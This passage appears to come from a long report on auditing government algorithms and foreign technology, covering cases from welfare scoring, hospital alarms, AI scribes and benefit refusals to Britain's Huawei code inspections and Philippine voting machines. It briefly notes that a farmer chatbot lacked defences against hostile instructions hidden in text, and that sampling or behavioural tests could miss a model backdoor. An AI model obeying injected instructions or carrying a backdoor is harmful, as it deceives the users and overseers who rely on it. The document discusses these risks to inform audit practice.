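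Scores also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell. When the government announced the system, Eticas publicly warned that it would act as a poverty detector, so the auditor already had an opinion of the system before the audit. Outsiders can't judge whether that opinion affected the findings, because the institutions that commissioned the report received it in March 2020 and never released it. They also can't tell whether the ministry corrected anything. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume the system is still scoring children.

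### Uneven errors in a hospital

The Inter-American Development Bank did publish the other Eticas audit, including detailed figures. It examined Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient is getting worse. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Eticas analysed 2,874 records from one hospital in the south of the country, each including the patient's sex and age, the system's prediction and what happened to the patient. The developer supplied the records, so the auditors relied on it to select them fairly.

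Robot Laura predicts which hospital patients will die, and its developer deliberately set it to raise too many alarms. It predicted death for 31.2 percent of men, of whom 17.4 percent died, and for 26.2 percent of women, of whom 12.3 percent died. It missed only 5 to 6 percent. This tradeoff is reasonable if an unnecessary alarm takes a nurse a few minutes.

However, the errors were uneven across groups. Among patients aged 18 to 39, alarms were correct 67.9 percent of the time for men and 39.3 percent for women. The system was also more likely to miss women under 60 who were in danger, and the gap exceeded the auditors' limit for differences between groups. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff about younger women and that the developer reconsider the alarm threshold. Splitting 2,874 records by age and sex leaves some small groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Anyone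 who can use a spreadsheet could repeat the analysis at another hospital that stores the same few columns of data.

The thirteen lighter assessments with GIZ examined most systems at an earlier stage, when changes are easier to make. Project teams volunteered their documents, code and training data. The assessors recommended anonymizing farmers' records and improving the balance of men and women in the data for a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs. They also recommended adding population and construction data to Rwanda's landslide warning system so that its risk maps would reflect changes in where people live.

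One of the thirteen systems closely resembles the benefits assistant. It answers questions from farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar by searching a collection of documents. The team checked replies against a set of test questions and had people review sensitive topics. But the system had no structured defence against hostile instructions hidden in text, and there was no plan for incidents involving AI. Several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service, which raised the question of who would be responsible for bad advice.

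Galdon Clavell and Magaard report finding risks worth acting on in every system they assessed. A firm that looks for risks will nearly always find some, so this result is weak evidence of how serious the risks were. The project teams gained no certificate, advantage in bidding or extra funding for following the auditors' advice.

### What audit offices found

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements (*An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government*, 2022). The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Unlike the child-welfare report, these findings were public. The court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) records that the minister responsible for digitisation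 promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings and to inform parliament before the summer.

That response didn't solve the wider problem. Two years later, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit. They had not weighed the risks of more than half, and only 5 percent were in the public register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors reported that the probation service used faulty algorithms to assess whether prisoners would reoffend (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

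The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province bought generative AI, including AI scribes. These scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of scribes after sending each bidder the same two simulated recordings. Medical evaluators read the resulting notes, and the audit lists the errors they found.

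| Error in the notes | Approved suppliers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a referral nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing details of mental health problems in at least one of the two tests | 17 |

Supply Ontario had these comments before it approved the suppliers. But accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a supplier could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. Suppliers also produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. They could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

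The auditors found all this by reading the procurement file, without examining any models. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, written by doctors who use scribes and published in Healthy Debate, argues that the agency's reliance on suppliers' own statements matters more than the invented details that made the headlines. Will Falk, a consultant, objected that the evaluation was several years old and that better systems had since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). His objection is fair for the error counts, which came from only two recordings anyway, but the scoring scheme would still let a bad product through, however new it was.

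The same audit shows that little of a government's AI use may go through procurement. Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website approved for Ontario's public servants, but it accounted for just 6 percent of their use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025.

Canada's federal auditors tested the tax agency by making 167 calls to its staff, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely*. They also put questions to Charlie, a chatbot that followed fixed rules. Charlie was right about a third of the time, while human agents gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers about personal income tax (CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025)). Testing only the chatbot would have missed the larger problem, which was the accuracy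 of the staff's answers.

However, Charlie answered only six questions in the audit and got two right, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. With so few questions, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 78 percent. Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) describes how the Canada Revenue Agency turned Charlie into a generative chatbot in November 2025. The agency reported about 90 percent accuracy in tests before release, but the new version's accuracy with real taxpayers is unknown.

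### Deciding a sample of cases again

Brazil has used large-scale outcome audits, which check real decisions instead of the model. Its social security agency, INSS, analysed 2.2 million claims automatically in 2023, 70 percent more than the year before, according to Anota Manaus. The federal audit court estimated that 10.94 percent of the automatic refusals in 2024 were wrong, compared with 13.20 percent of refusals by staff.

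Imenes (2025), who reported these figures, added them together and concluded that at least 24.14 percent of claims had been affected. The two percentages should not be added, because each refers to a different group of refusals, so the overall error rate must lie between them. The automatic system therefore did slightly better than staff, although it may have received the easier claims. The court also found that another 28.64 percent of the cases it analysed had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrongful refusal.

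INSS's own auditors examined 261 automatic refusals to find their causes. They found that 110 of them, or 42 percent, resulted from answers on the application form that contradicted the claimant's attachments or the government's records (INSS). A test of the software alone would probably have missed this cause. Clearer questions on the form might prevent many of these refusals without changing the decision software.

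A small team could run an outcome audit of the benefits assistant. Suppose the office used it in 8,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals last year. An auditor from outside the office draws 150 of each at random from the complete list. A clerk removes the decision and the assistant's draft from each file. Two experienced caseworkers then decide each case independently, using the rules in force on the original date, and a third settles any disagreement. If the first two each spend half an hour per case, their work takes 300 hours in total, or about eight weeks for one person.

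Suppose the team finds 18 wrong refusals and 3 wrong approvals. The error rates are then 12 percent for refusals and 2 percent for approvals, which suggests about 240 wrong refusals and 160 wrong approvals over the year, or 4 percent of all decisions. Dividing the 21 errors by the 300 cases would give 7 percent, which is too high because refusals make up half the sample but only a fifth of all decisions. The estimate of 240 is rough, and the true number of wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 360.

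The team next finds out what happened to the 18 claimants and asks the office to reopen their cases. It uses the logs to trace each error to an outdated document, a bad instruction, the model's reply or a caseworker's change. It should also check a sample of decisions that staff made without the assistant, because 12 percent would be an improvement if the office had been wrongly refusing 15 percent before.

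Claim files leave out everyone who didn't claim. If the assistant wrongly told the widow that she didn't qualify, she may never have applied, and the only record of the mistake would be in the chat log. The team also needs a random sample of conversations.

Many offices don't keep the records this method requires. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that data on what happens to people often doesn't exist, because developers have no reason to collect it and public offices may lack the means. INSS's auditors found that the agency had poorly documented the cases it closed automatically. A benefits office should save the original file, the assistant's draft, the final decision and the model version from the first day, since it can't easily reconstruct them later.

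### Refused access and a court order

In the Indian state of Telangana, the Samagra Vedika system links government records to decide whether people qualify for welfare. Reporters found families who had wrongly lost their benefits. Maher Bee, for example, couldn't get subsidised food because an algorithm had incorrectly recorded that her family owned a car (Pulitzer Center). A senior state official replied that the old in-person checks had been opaque and had led to corruption, and that the new system was transparent.

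The human rights organisation Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit the system. The authorities had refused to release the source code and data because the supplier, Posidex, had rights over them. Amnesty then planned to buy access to Posidex's general-purpose product, feed it invented records and see which ones it wrongly matched, but the price was too high. One of the reporters never received the files they had requested, even though an appeal authority had ordered the government to release them (Pulitzer Center).

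Individual cases like Maher Bee's are good evidence that the system made mistakes, but they can't show how often. The state government had all the case files, so it could have found out by deciding a random sample of the cases again. Amnesty also observed that nearly all successful outside audits were of systems that a public agency had built or legally owned. A government that buys a product therefore has to secure access for auditors in the purchase contract, because freedom-of-information law may not provide it later.

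A court in Buenos Aires obtained access to the city's face recognition system, which outsiders had not been able to get. The city introduced the system in 2019, reportedly using software from the Russian company NtechLab, and said it would use it only to find fugitives (Abel, 2026, in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*). Two Argentine organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system in court. The judge ordered an inspection of the monitoring centre, then obtained the official list of wanted people and a record of whose biometric data the city had requested.

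CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed* (2023) reports that Buenos Aires had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people. The list of fugitives never had more than about 40,000 names. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) reports that a court-appointed expert confirmed that the search engine included 15,459 people who weren't on the list.

Comparing two lists takes no knowledge of machine learning, but someone needed the power to demand them. A behavioural test could not have replaced this comparison, because the software could have matched every face correctly while the police searched for thousands of people they had no right to look for.

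A judge ruled Buenos Aires's facial recognition system unconstitutional in September 2022, and an appeal court agreed the following April. The city can't restart it until working oversight bodies are in place and investigators have checked whether it treats groups of people differently. The two sides then disagreed about how to audit it. The organisations considered a proposal for black-box testing insufficient for such a critical system, and the city's security ministry suggested switching the system on and auditing it while it ran (Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*). The system was still suspended when Amnesty published its 2026 report.

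### Is the black box a myth?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the black box "largely a myth", because in their experience examining outcomes matters more in an audit than access to a model's weights. The evidence mostly supports them on the weights. Nobody needed the weights to find the errors in Ontario, the wrongful refusals in Brazil or the illegal searches in Buenos Aires. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit also concluded that the algorithms it had examined "were not black boxes", but warned that the government could become dependent on outside suppliers.

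But most of these auditors had privileged access to something other than the model's weights, such as a ministry's data, a procurement file or a court's evidence. Outcomes alone wouldn't have revealed the worst fault in the child-welfare model. It could have predicted family separation very accurately, and only an account of how the developers had chosen that target showed that it was the wrong thing to predict. An auditor who works without the weights still needs documents and people to question.

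Many of the audited systems also produced a score or a yes-or-no prediction that an auditor could compare with a later event. A language model writes a different reply to every question, and a person has to judge each one. A small buyer also can't reliably check for some risks by reviewing cases. A sample of 300 decisions would probably miss a backdoor, as would a behavioural test, and a case file doesn't show whether a cloud host has kept a copy of a claimant's messages.

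Outcome audits can also miss faults in how a developer built and tested a model. In Argentina's teenage-pregnancy system, for example, the university's auditors found contamination in the training data. If the same cases appear in both the training data and the developer's test, the test score will be too high because the model was trained on the answers. Auditors who checked only outcomes might find that the system performs worse than promised, but they wouldn't learn why.

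The paper also attributes the shortage of audits to funding rather than capacity, arguing that people acquire auditing skills once somebody pays. The Eticas work supports this view, since small teams with modest budgets carried out all of it and every project began when a funder chose to pay. Money would also have helped in Telangana, where the price of the software ended the audit, but it wouldn't have overcome the government's refusal to release the code.

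Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint," meaning the capacity to act on a system's output, such as getting a landslide warning to a village. But a government also needs people who can act on an audit. Even in the Netherlands, the bodies that supervise local governments' AI have limited capacity and expertise, according to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024). A legal requirement isn't enough by itself either. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered by the law published one.

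A lack of funding therefore explains the lack of specialist audits better than the lack of outcome audits. A benefits office that can spare eight weeks of caseworkers' time needs little outside money to decide 300 cases again. But it does need usable records, an auditor whom its managers can't overrule, and enough staff to reopen the cases that were wrongly decided.

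## What happened when states inspected foreign telecom equipment?

For more than a decade, specialists with government security clearance read the source code of telecom equipment that a foreign company had sold to British network operators. The auditors who found errors in Ontario's AI scribes and Brazil's benefit refusals, by contrast, never looked inside the software. The British inspection is probably the most thorough review of a foreign supplier's products that any government has described in public.

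The supplier was Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for phone masts and telephone exchanges. By July 2019 it had an estimated 44 percent of the British market for full-fibre networks and 35 percent for mobile access networks, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022).

### A laboratory that the supplier owned

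The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the government decided who could work there, because all permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

That requirement made recruitment slow. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 job offers, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2016). Nine people accepted, but one dropped out before starting. In 2017 three recruits who had already begun work failed their clearance and had to leave.

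From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. Its first chair was Ciaran Martin of the intelligence agency GCHQ, who went on to lead GCHQ's new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecom industry. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision in a dispute. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security.

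Ernst & Young, an outside firm paid by the government, checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, the choice of products to examine, and whether Huawei delivered what the centre asked for. For 2019 they found that Huawei had been late with 5 of 30 requests for hardware and 3 of 27 for software, and that three reports of minor faults had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators saw them. An ordinary auditor can find lapses like these by comparing dates. Ernst & Young did not judge the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

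Supplier ownership made the arrangement possible, though it also seems like a weakness. Huawei was willing to let its source code into a building that its own security teams had approved. The yearly audits found no major interference, although they covered only the controls that the government and Huawei had agreed to test.

### What 39 people could examine

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports that they completed 42 product evaluations that year, each a security analysis of a single Huawei product. They also completed four larger evaluations of several products working together as they would in an operator's network. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and the centre kept to that schedule.

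The centre had more work because Britain's mobile operators used different software. The four operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. Huawei said all five came from a single product line, but the patches that separated them were so large that the centre had to analyse different code for each operator.

Huawei also said that the same product line served customers worldwide. The HCSEC Oversight Board had seen no evidence of this and concluded that the centre could not use other countries' analysis. A small state that hoped to rely on the British findings would have the same problem. It would know that Huawei's engineering had been poor in Britain, but not which faults were in its own network, unless it could show that its operators ran one of the versions examined in Banbury.

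### Matching the code to the machine

Network equipment runs a binary, or executable file. If the binary doesn't correspond to the source code, the inspectors may have spent a year reading code that the equipment doesn't run. Establishing that the two correspond, which is called binary equivalence, takes five steps.

1. The supplier hands over the source code and the build environment, meaning all the tools and settings it uses to turn the code into a binary.
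2. The inspectors read and test the source code.
3. They build the product from that code on their own machines.
4. They compare their binary with the one the supplier released for sale. The two need not be identical, since a build may record the time at which it ran, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference.
5. They confirm that the operators have installed the released binary.

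The centre first tried this in 2011 and couldn't do it, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide everything, and within a year it had sent all the code again. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

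The centre had therefore worked from incomplete code for about its first six years. In 2016 the board told the government that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2017) reached the same conclusion, although the board had by then learned of the missing code. Nothing in the board's reports suggests that Huawei was hiding a backdoor there, but a favourable verdict from competent, well-supervised inspectors had rested on less evidence than its readers would have assumed.

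Even with the full code, the centre faced a second obstacle because Huawei could not reliably build the same product twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) describes build machines that still contained code from earlier products, and old tools that could produce different results from the same input. Some components had the same version number but significantly different contents. One piece of broadband equipment passed the test, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. The board wondered whether there was any point in continuing until Huawei had rebuilt the whole process.

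By the end of 2019, the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. This had taken eight years, and each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a routine result of Huawei's normal process.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Binary equivalence | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | Early work "shows promise" | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
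| 2017 | 27 | One product can be built repeatably | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Still one product; others in testing | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24, in a year of lockdowns | Eight builds | No overall improvement in quality |

Matching source code to a binary shows only that the inspectors read the code the binary was built from. The HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that a match gives no assurance that the code is secure or well written.

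### Poor engineering, without signs of sabotage

The code they read was often bad. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, and the number rose significantly in 2019. Many were elementary, such as passwords left at their factory settings, weak encryption, and memory errors that an outsider could trigger by sending a badly formed message. The NCSC attributed the increase partly to better inspection and partly to a few very poorly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

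One discovery shows why inspectors needed the source code. Huawei's own rules required its programmers to replace certain risky functions with safer ones. The centre found places where someone had redefined a safe function so that it behaved like an unsafe one, which a search for forbidden names alone would have missed. The NCSC concluded that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

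In 2019 the centre found critical faults in fixed-line broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to protect their networks. Huawei patched the faults on time, but the patch added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. That year, only 17 percent of the circuit boards that relied on an ageing operating system had been updated or replaced, although the system's normal support was due to end in 2020.

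From 2018 the board could therefore offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The NCSC traced the faults to poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. A range of attackers could exploit them, but the NCSC knew of no case in which anyone had done so in Britain. Its view of the cause was a judgement about the general pattern, because nobody could check each of several hundred faults and rule out a deliberate weakness made to look careless.

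The law firm Skadden noted in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that the problems were serious even without state involvement, and argued that the technical detail strengthened US officials' concerns. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software. The board described this as an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

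### Sanctions from a third country

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and it later added Huawei's British company. The centre belonged to that company, so the restrictions applied to its inspectors too. The restrictions delayed or blocked some purchases of testing tools, although the centre still finished that year's programme.

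The larger effect was that Huawei began replacing American components in its products, so the inspectors had to examine hardware they had never seen. In 2020 the United States tightened its rules again, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC advised that it could no longer be confident of checking some of the affected products. In July 2020 the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

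The centre kept operating by moving, on 1 November 2020, to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American list but still belonged indirectly to Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that Huawei had fixed the vulnerabilities the centre reported, and that only a quarter of the boards with the old operating system still needed attention. But new evaluations kept finding similar problems, and the Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in quality.

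The 2021 report also describes two problems with the centre's independence. An unspecified contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Briefly at the end of 2020, the centre's director also had no valid letter from Huawei delegating control of money and staff. Huawei issued a new letter, and the board found no harm, but both problems arose even though an intelligence agency chaired the board and an auditor visited every year.

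### The removal order

In October 2022 the UK government made its policy legally binding through orders to 35 network operators. *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) attributes the 5G ban to the effect of US sanctions on Huawei's supply chain. The order itself, *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, gives a longer list of reasons.

Several of the British government's reasons for its order on Huawei have little to do with what the inspectors found. Huawei is based in China, where the law can compel companies and their employees to act against British interests. The government added that the Chinese state could direct an employee without Huawei's knowledge, which created a risk of hidden malicious functions. Operators were also becoming dependent on one company. The government did cite the board's reports in the order as evidence of poor quality, and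 said that sanctions had made it "significantly more challenging and potentially impossible" to check new products.

Inspection continued after the order. Huawei equipment could stay in some networks, including parts of the fibre network, but from April 2023 operators could use it only if the centre, or an approved alternative, had evaluated it first. The same rule applied to software updates, except that an operator could install an urgent patch before it was evaluated. The operator then needed the government's agreement to keep using the patch.

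The UK government published no annual report on its Huawei inspections after 2021, although the work continued long after that, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. In June 2024 it emerged that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced the oversight board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Without published findings, outsiders can't check whether the new arrangements are stronger.

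Enforcement also took time. In March 2025, more than two years after the order, the rules still didn't define the "turnover" used to calculate fines for breaking the order, so ministers asked parliament to approve a definition (debate in Parallel Parliament, *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025*, 2025). The deadline for 5G networks is still the end of 2027.

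### Did the inspection work?

The NCSC called the discovery of so many faults "an indication of the model working properly". There is a good case for this, since operators learned about hundreds of weaknesses they would otherwise have missed, and the NCSC could order Huawei to rewrite bad code. Even the limited assurance was possible only because the centre had made the equipment's defects fairly well understood. Ministers told parliament that Britain knew more about Huawei and its risks than any other country did (Parallel Parliament).

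In April 2019 the Conservative MP Julian Lewis, one of the critics, asked whether the government accepted that Huawei was intimately linked with the Chinese state and its intelligence services. The minister, David Lidington, replied that Huawei was legally a private firm and referred to a review of telecom security. *Deputy Prime Minister* (Lewis, 2019) reproduces the exchange. No evaluation in Banbury could have settled the matter, because the centre could find faults already in the code but couldn't establish what Huawei would do if Beijing gave it an order, or what would be in next year's update.

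In June 2019, another MP asked about the danger of examining 5G equipment only after operators had installed it. The government answered that the centre's programme followed the operators' commercial plans, and declined to say which equipment the centre had examined (Parallel Parliament). Late examination was a practical weakness, which the 2022 rule requiring evaluation first largely corrected.

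Huawei told the government, with some justification, that its products received more scrutiny than its rivals' and that nobody had shown they were of lower quality. Britain had no similar centre for Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, and published no comparable count of faults in their equipment. The removal order requires Huawei equipment to be at least as good as equivalent equipment from other suppliers, which is hard to judge without examining both. The UK government replied that the combined risks from Huawei were significantly greater and that treating all suppliers equally couldn't manage them. The government's argument is stronger on Chinese law and dependence on Huawei than on relative quality.

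Britain has since added security duties that apply regardless of who makes the equipment. *Gov Publish Response to Revision of UK Telecommunications Security Code* (Jackson, 2026) reports that ministers were revising the accompanying code of practice in June 2026.

The centre was good at finding faults and getting them fixed, and most of its staff spent their time on that. But it could never tell ministers whether to trust the supplier, and they eventually decided that largely on other grounds.

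### States without such a centre

Few governments could find 39 security-cleared specialists to inspect a single supplier's equipment, or persuade the supplier to pay for them. Most governments have relied on one of four cheaper methods.

**Shared certification** spreads the cost across many buyers. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which uses test requirements from the standards body 3GPP. An approved auditor examines how a supplier develops and maintains its products, and an accredited laboratory tests individual products against the published requirements. The supplier pays and chooses the auditor and laboratory from those the scheme recognises.

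Huawei announced in August 2020 that its 5G base-station and core equipment had passed NESAS. But the British inspectors had found only limited improvement in its 5G products over the 4G ones, and no evidence of a real change in how Huawei worked. The two results are compatible because NESAS checks whether a product meets a common baseline, while the inspectors read the code behind it. A small state can ask for a NESAS report at no cost, but it should check that the report covers the version it is buying.

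**Judging the supplier and its home state** does not require examining the product. The EU's 5G toolbox, which member states agreed on in January 2020, recommends that governments assess each supplier's risk profile and restrict high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network. The factors include the supplier's ties to its home government, its ownership, whether its home country's laws provide democratic checks, and the quality of its products.

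The toolbox was voluntary, and countries applied it unevenly. By mid-2023 ten member states had restricted or banned Huawei, and Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, was urging the others to follow (City AM). In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make such restrictions compulsory through a revised Cybersecurity Act. The EU would be able to designate high-risk suppliers from countries that raise security concerns, and mobile operators would have 36 months after the list of suppliers is published to remove their key components. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it takes effect.

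Estonia, with 1.3 million people, put a similar idea into law in 2020. Operators must tell the authorities what hardware and software they use in their networks and get permission for it. The criteria for judging a manufacturer include whether its home country belongs to the EU, NATO or the OECD and respects the rule of law. Lawyers, diplomats and security officials can apply most of these criteria without reading code, which makes the method realistic for a small state.

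This method is also crude, because it treats good and bad products from the same country alike and does not detect careless engineering by suppliers from friendly countries. It can also be expensive, because the operator has to replace equipment that may have been working well.

Even a small national laboratory can find something important. In 2021 Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre examined three 5G phones on sale in the country, made by the Chinese companies Huawei, Xiaomi and OnePlus. On the Xiaomi phone it found software that could block content using a regularly downloaded list of banned terms. The list had 449 terms at the time, including "Free Tibet" and references to Taiwanese independence. The blocking function was switched off for the European market, but the laboratory concluded that Xiaomi could turn it on remotely. Lithuania's deputy defence minister advised people not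 to buy new Chinese phones and to get rid of the ones they had.

Xiaomi denied censoring its users. Germany's federal cyber agency then investigated for several months and reported in January 2022 that it had found no anomalies requiring further action. Its statement was brief, so it is hard to tell whether the agency disagreed about the facts or about their importance. Lithuania was also in a bitter diplomatic dispute with China over Taiwan at the time. Still, the list was a readable file on a phone that anyone could buy, so other researchers could look for it. Testers who only used the phone normally would have seen nothing, because the function was off.

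The fourth method is **finding problems after installation**, though few governments choose it. Huawei built a national data centre for Papua New Guinea, which opened in 2018, with a Chinese loan of about $53 million. An Australian-funded report for Papua New Guinea's cyber security centre found that the data centre's network did not match the intended design. The encryption was outdated, and the firewalls did not protect important switches. Some firewalls' makers had stopped supporting them two years before the data centre opened. The Australian Financial Review published the findings in 2020. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

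Australia had an interest in a damaging report because it had banned Huawei from its own 5G networks and was competing with China for influence in the Pacific. But most of these findings are easy to check. An IT manager with the contract drawings and the manufacturers' lists of support dates could have caught the wrong layout and the expired firewalls before the government accepted the building. The data centre also lacked money for maintenance and software licences, which the government could have found out just by drawing up a budget for the years after the opening.

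### What carries over to AI models

The British inspectors read the source code to find out what the product would do, and matched it to the binary to make sure they had read the right program. The matching involved an eight-year struggle with old build tools. It is far easier with an AI model, because comparing two digests of the weights takes minutes.

The first job has no equivalent for AI models yet. When the centre found a factory-set password, an engineer could point to the line of code responsible and change it. If the benefits assistant wrongly refuses widows, nobody can find a line in the model's weights that causes the refusals. Even an examiner with white-box access can't read through the model and confirm that it contains no other unwanted rule.

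The inspectors discovered that they had received only part of Huawei's code when they tried to rebuild a product and couldn't. An AI developer could also leave things out when it describes its training data, but an auditor couldn't detect the omission by retraining the model, because retraining wouldn't reproduce the same weights even from a complete description. The auditor would have to rely on records and interviews, as Ernst & Young did when it compared delivery dates.

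Much of an AI product is ordinary software. Programmers wrote the benefits assistant's code for searching documents, storing messages and applying filters, and an inspector can read that code and match it to the running program. The standing instructions are in plain language. The Lithuanian laboratory found the list of banned terms in similarly readable files, and an inspector could find a list of blocked topics in an AI product's filter just as easily if the product company handed over the files. A political slant in the model's weights would be harder to find.

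The five base-station versions suggest that small states hoping to share an auditor should ask in their contracts for the same version of the assistant, with the same model and filters, and keep only their documents and local instructions separate. If a product company maintains a different version for every customer, each ministry has to test its own and gets little from its neighbours' results.

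The British rule on updates may be the most useful one to copy. Even though a benefits office can't read an update to a model, it can keep staff from using the new version until that version passes the acceptance test.

Rules based on a supplier's home country work less well for AI than for telecom equipment. A buyer with no specialists can apply them, and they address a danger that testing can't rule out. But Estonia could turn away Huawei and still buy base stations from Sweden or Finland, both close partners. A small state that wants one of the strongest closed AI models has to choose mainly among American suppliers, and the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026. If the state applied its criteria evenly, it might find that no leading supplier passed. It would then have to accept a weaker model, run open weights on its own machines, or keep the foreign service out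 of any office that couldn't go a week without it.

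## What happened when states bought foreign voting machines?

British inspectors could examine Huawei's equipment in private because they only had to satisfy one government. An election commission that buys voting machines also has to satisfy losing candidates, so some countries let outsiders check the machines too. The Philippines, which has used foreign machines to count votes in its national elections since 2010, has one of the fullest records.

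Filipino voters fill in ovals on a paper ballot and feed it into a machine. The machine counts the marks, keeps the ballot, and sends its totals to a central system after the polls close. Before 2010, officials counted by hand. Goldsmith and Ruthrauff's *Case Study Report on the Philippines 2010 Elections* says this took up to 18 hours at a polling station, and adding up the results could take another 40 days. The delays made people anxious and raised the risk of violence.

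### What Philippine law requires

The Commission on Elections, known as Comelec, buys the machines and runs the elections. Under a 2007 law, a technical committee must certify that the system works properly, securely and accurately, and it relies on an established international laboratory to test it. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, lists what the committee needs before it can certify the system:

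- successful field tests and mock elections
- an audit of the software's accuracy and security
- a review of the source code
- a copy of the code at the central bank
- confirmation that the machines run the code that the laboratory reviewed
- a plan for breakdowns

The law also requires Comelec to open the source code "promptly" to any interested party or group for review. On paper, Filipinos have most of the protections that a buyer of AI might ask for, including escrow, an outside laboratory and proof of binary equivalence.

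### The 2010 certificate

Comelec bought its first nationwide system from Smartmatic, which Goldsmith and Ruthrauff describe as a Dutch-Venezuelan company. SysTest Labs, a Colorado testing firm, reviewed the code. It found no sign of code deliberately written to produce false results, and Smartmatic fixed the faults that SysTest rated critical or major. SysTest did not review the software that generated the ballots or the module that sent results by modem. It also missed the legal deadline, and the committee issued its certificate only two months before the vote.

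The Carter Center reports that SysTest tested the system against both American guidelines and Philippine law, although local critics objected that it had used the American guidelines instead of the law. The critics still had reason to worry, because the law required a way for voters to check whether the machine had registered their choices, and the certified system lacked one. Comelec began printing receipts for voters only in 2016, after the Supreme Court ordered it to.

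To link the reviewed code to the machines, engineers make a "trusted build". They turn the source code into the program in front of witnesses and compute the program's digest, or hash code. Pro V&V (2025), an Alabama laboratory, lists the dates, the building, the two laptops and the supplier's witness in its record of a build for Smartmatic. In 2010 Comelec published the digests of its build on its website, but the Carter Center's observers could not obtain documents showing that officials had compared them with the machines.

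### Ten ballots

A week before the 2010 election, poll workers in Manila tested their machines with ten marked ballots and counted the same ballots by hand. The machines had misread the votes for local offices. Smartmatic found that the back of the ballot, which listed the local candidates, was double-spaced, while the machines were set up to read single spacing.

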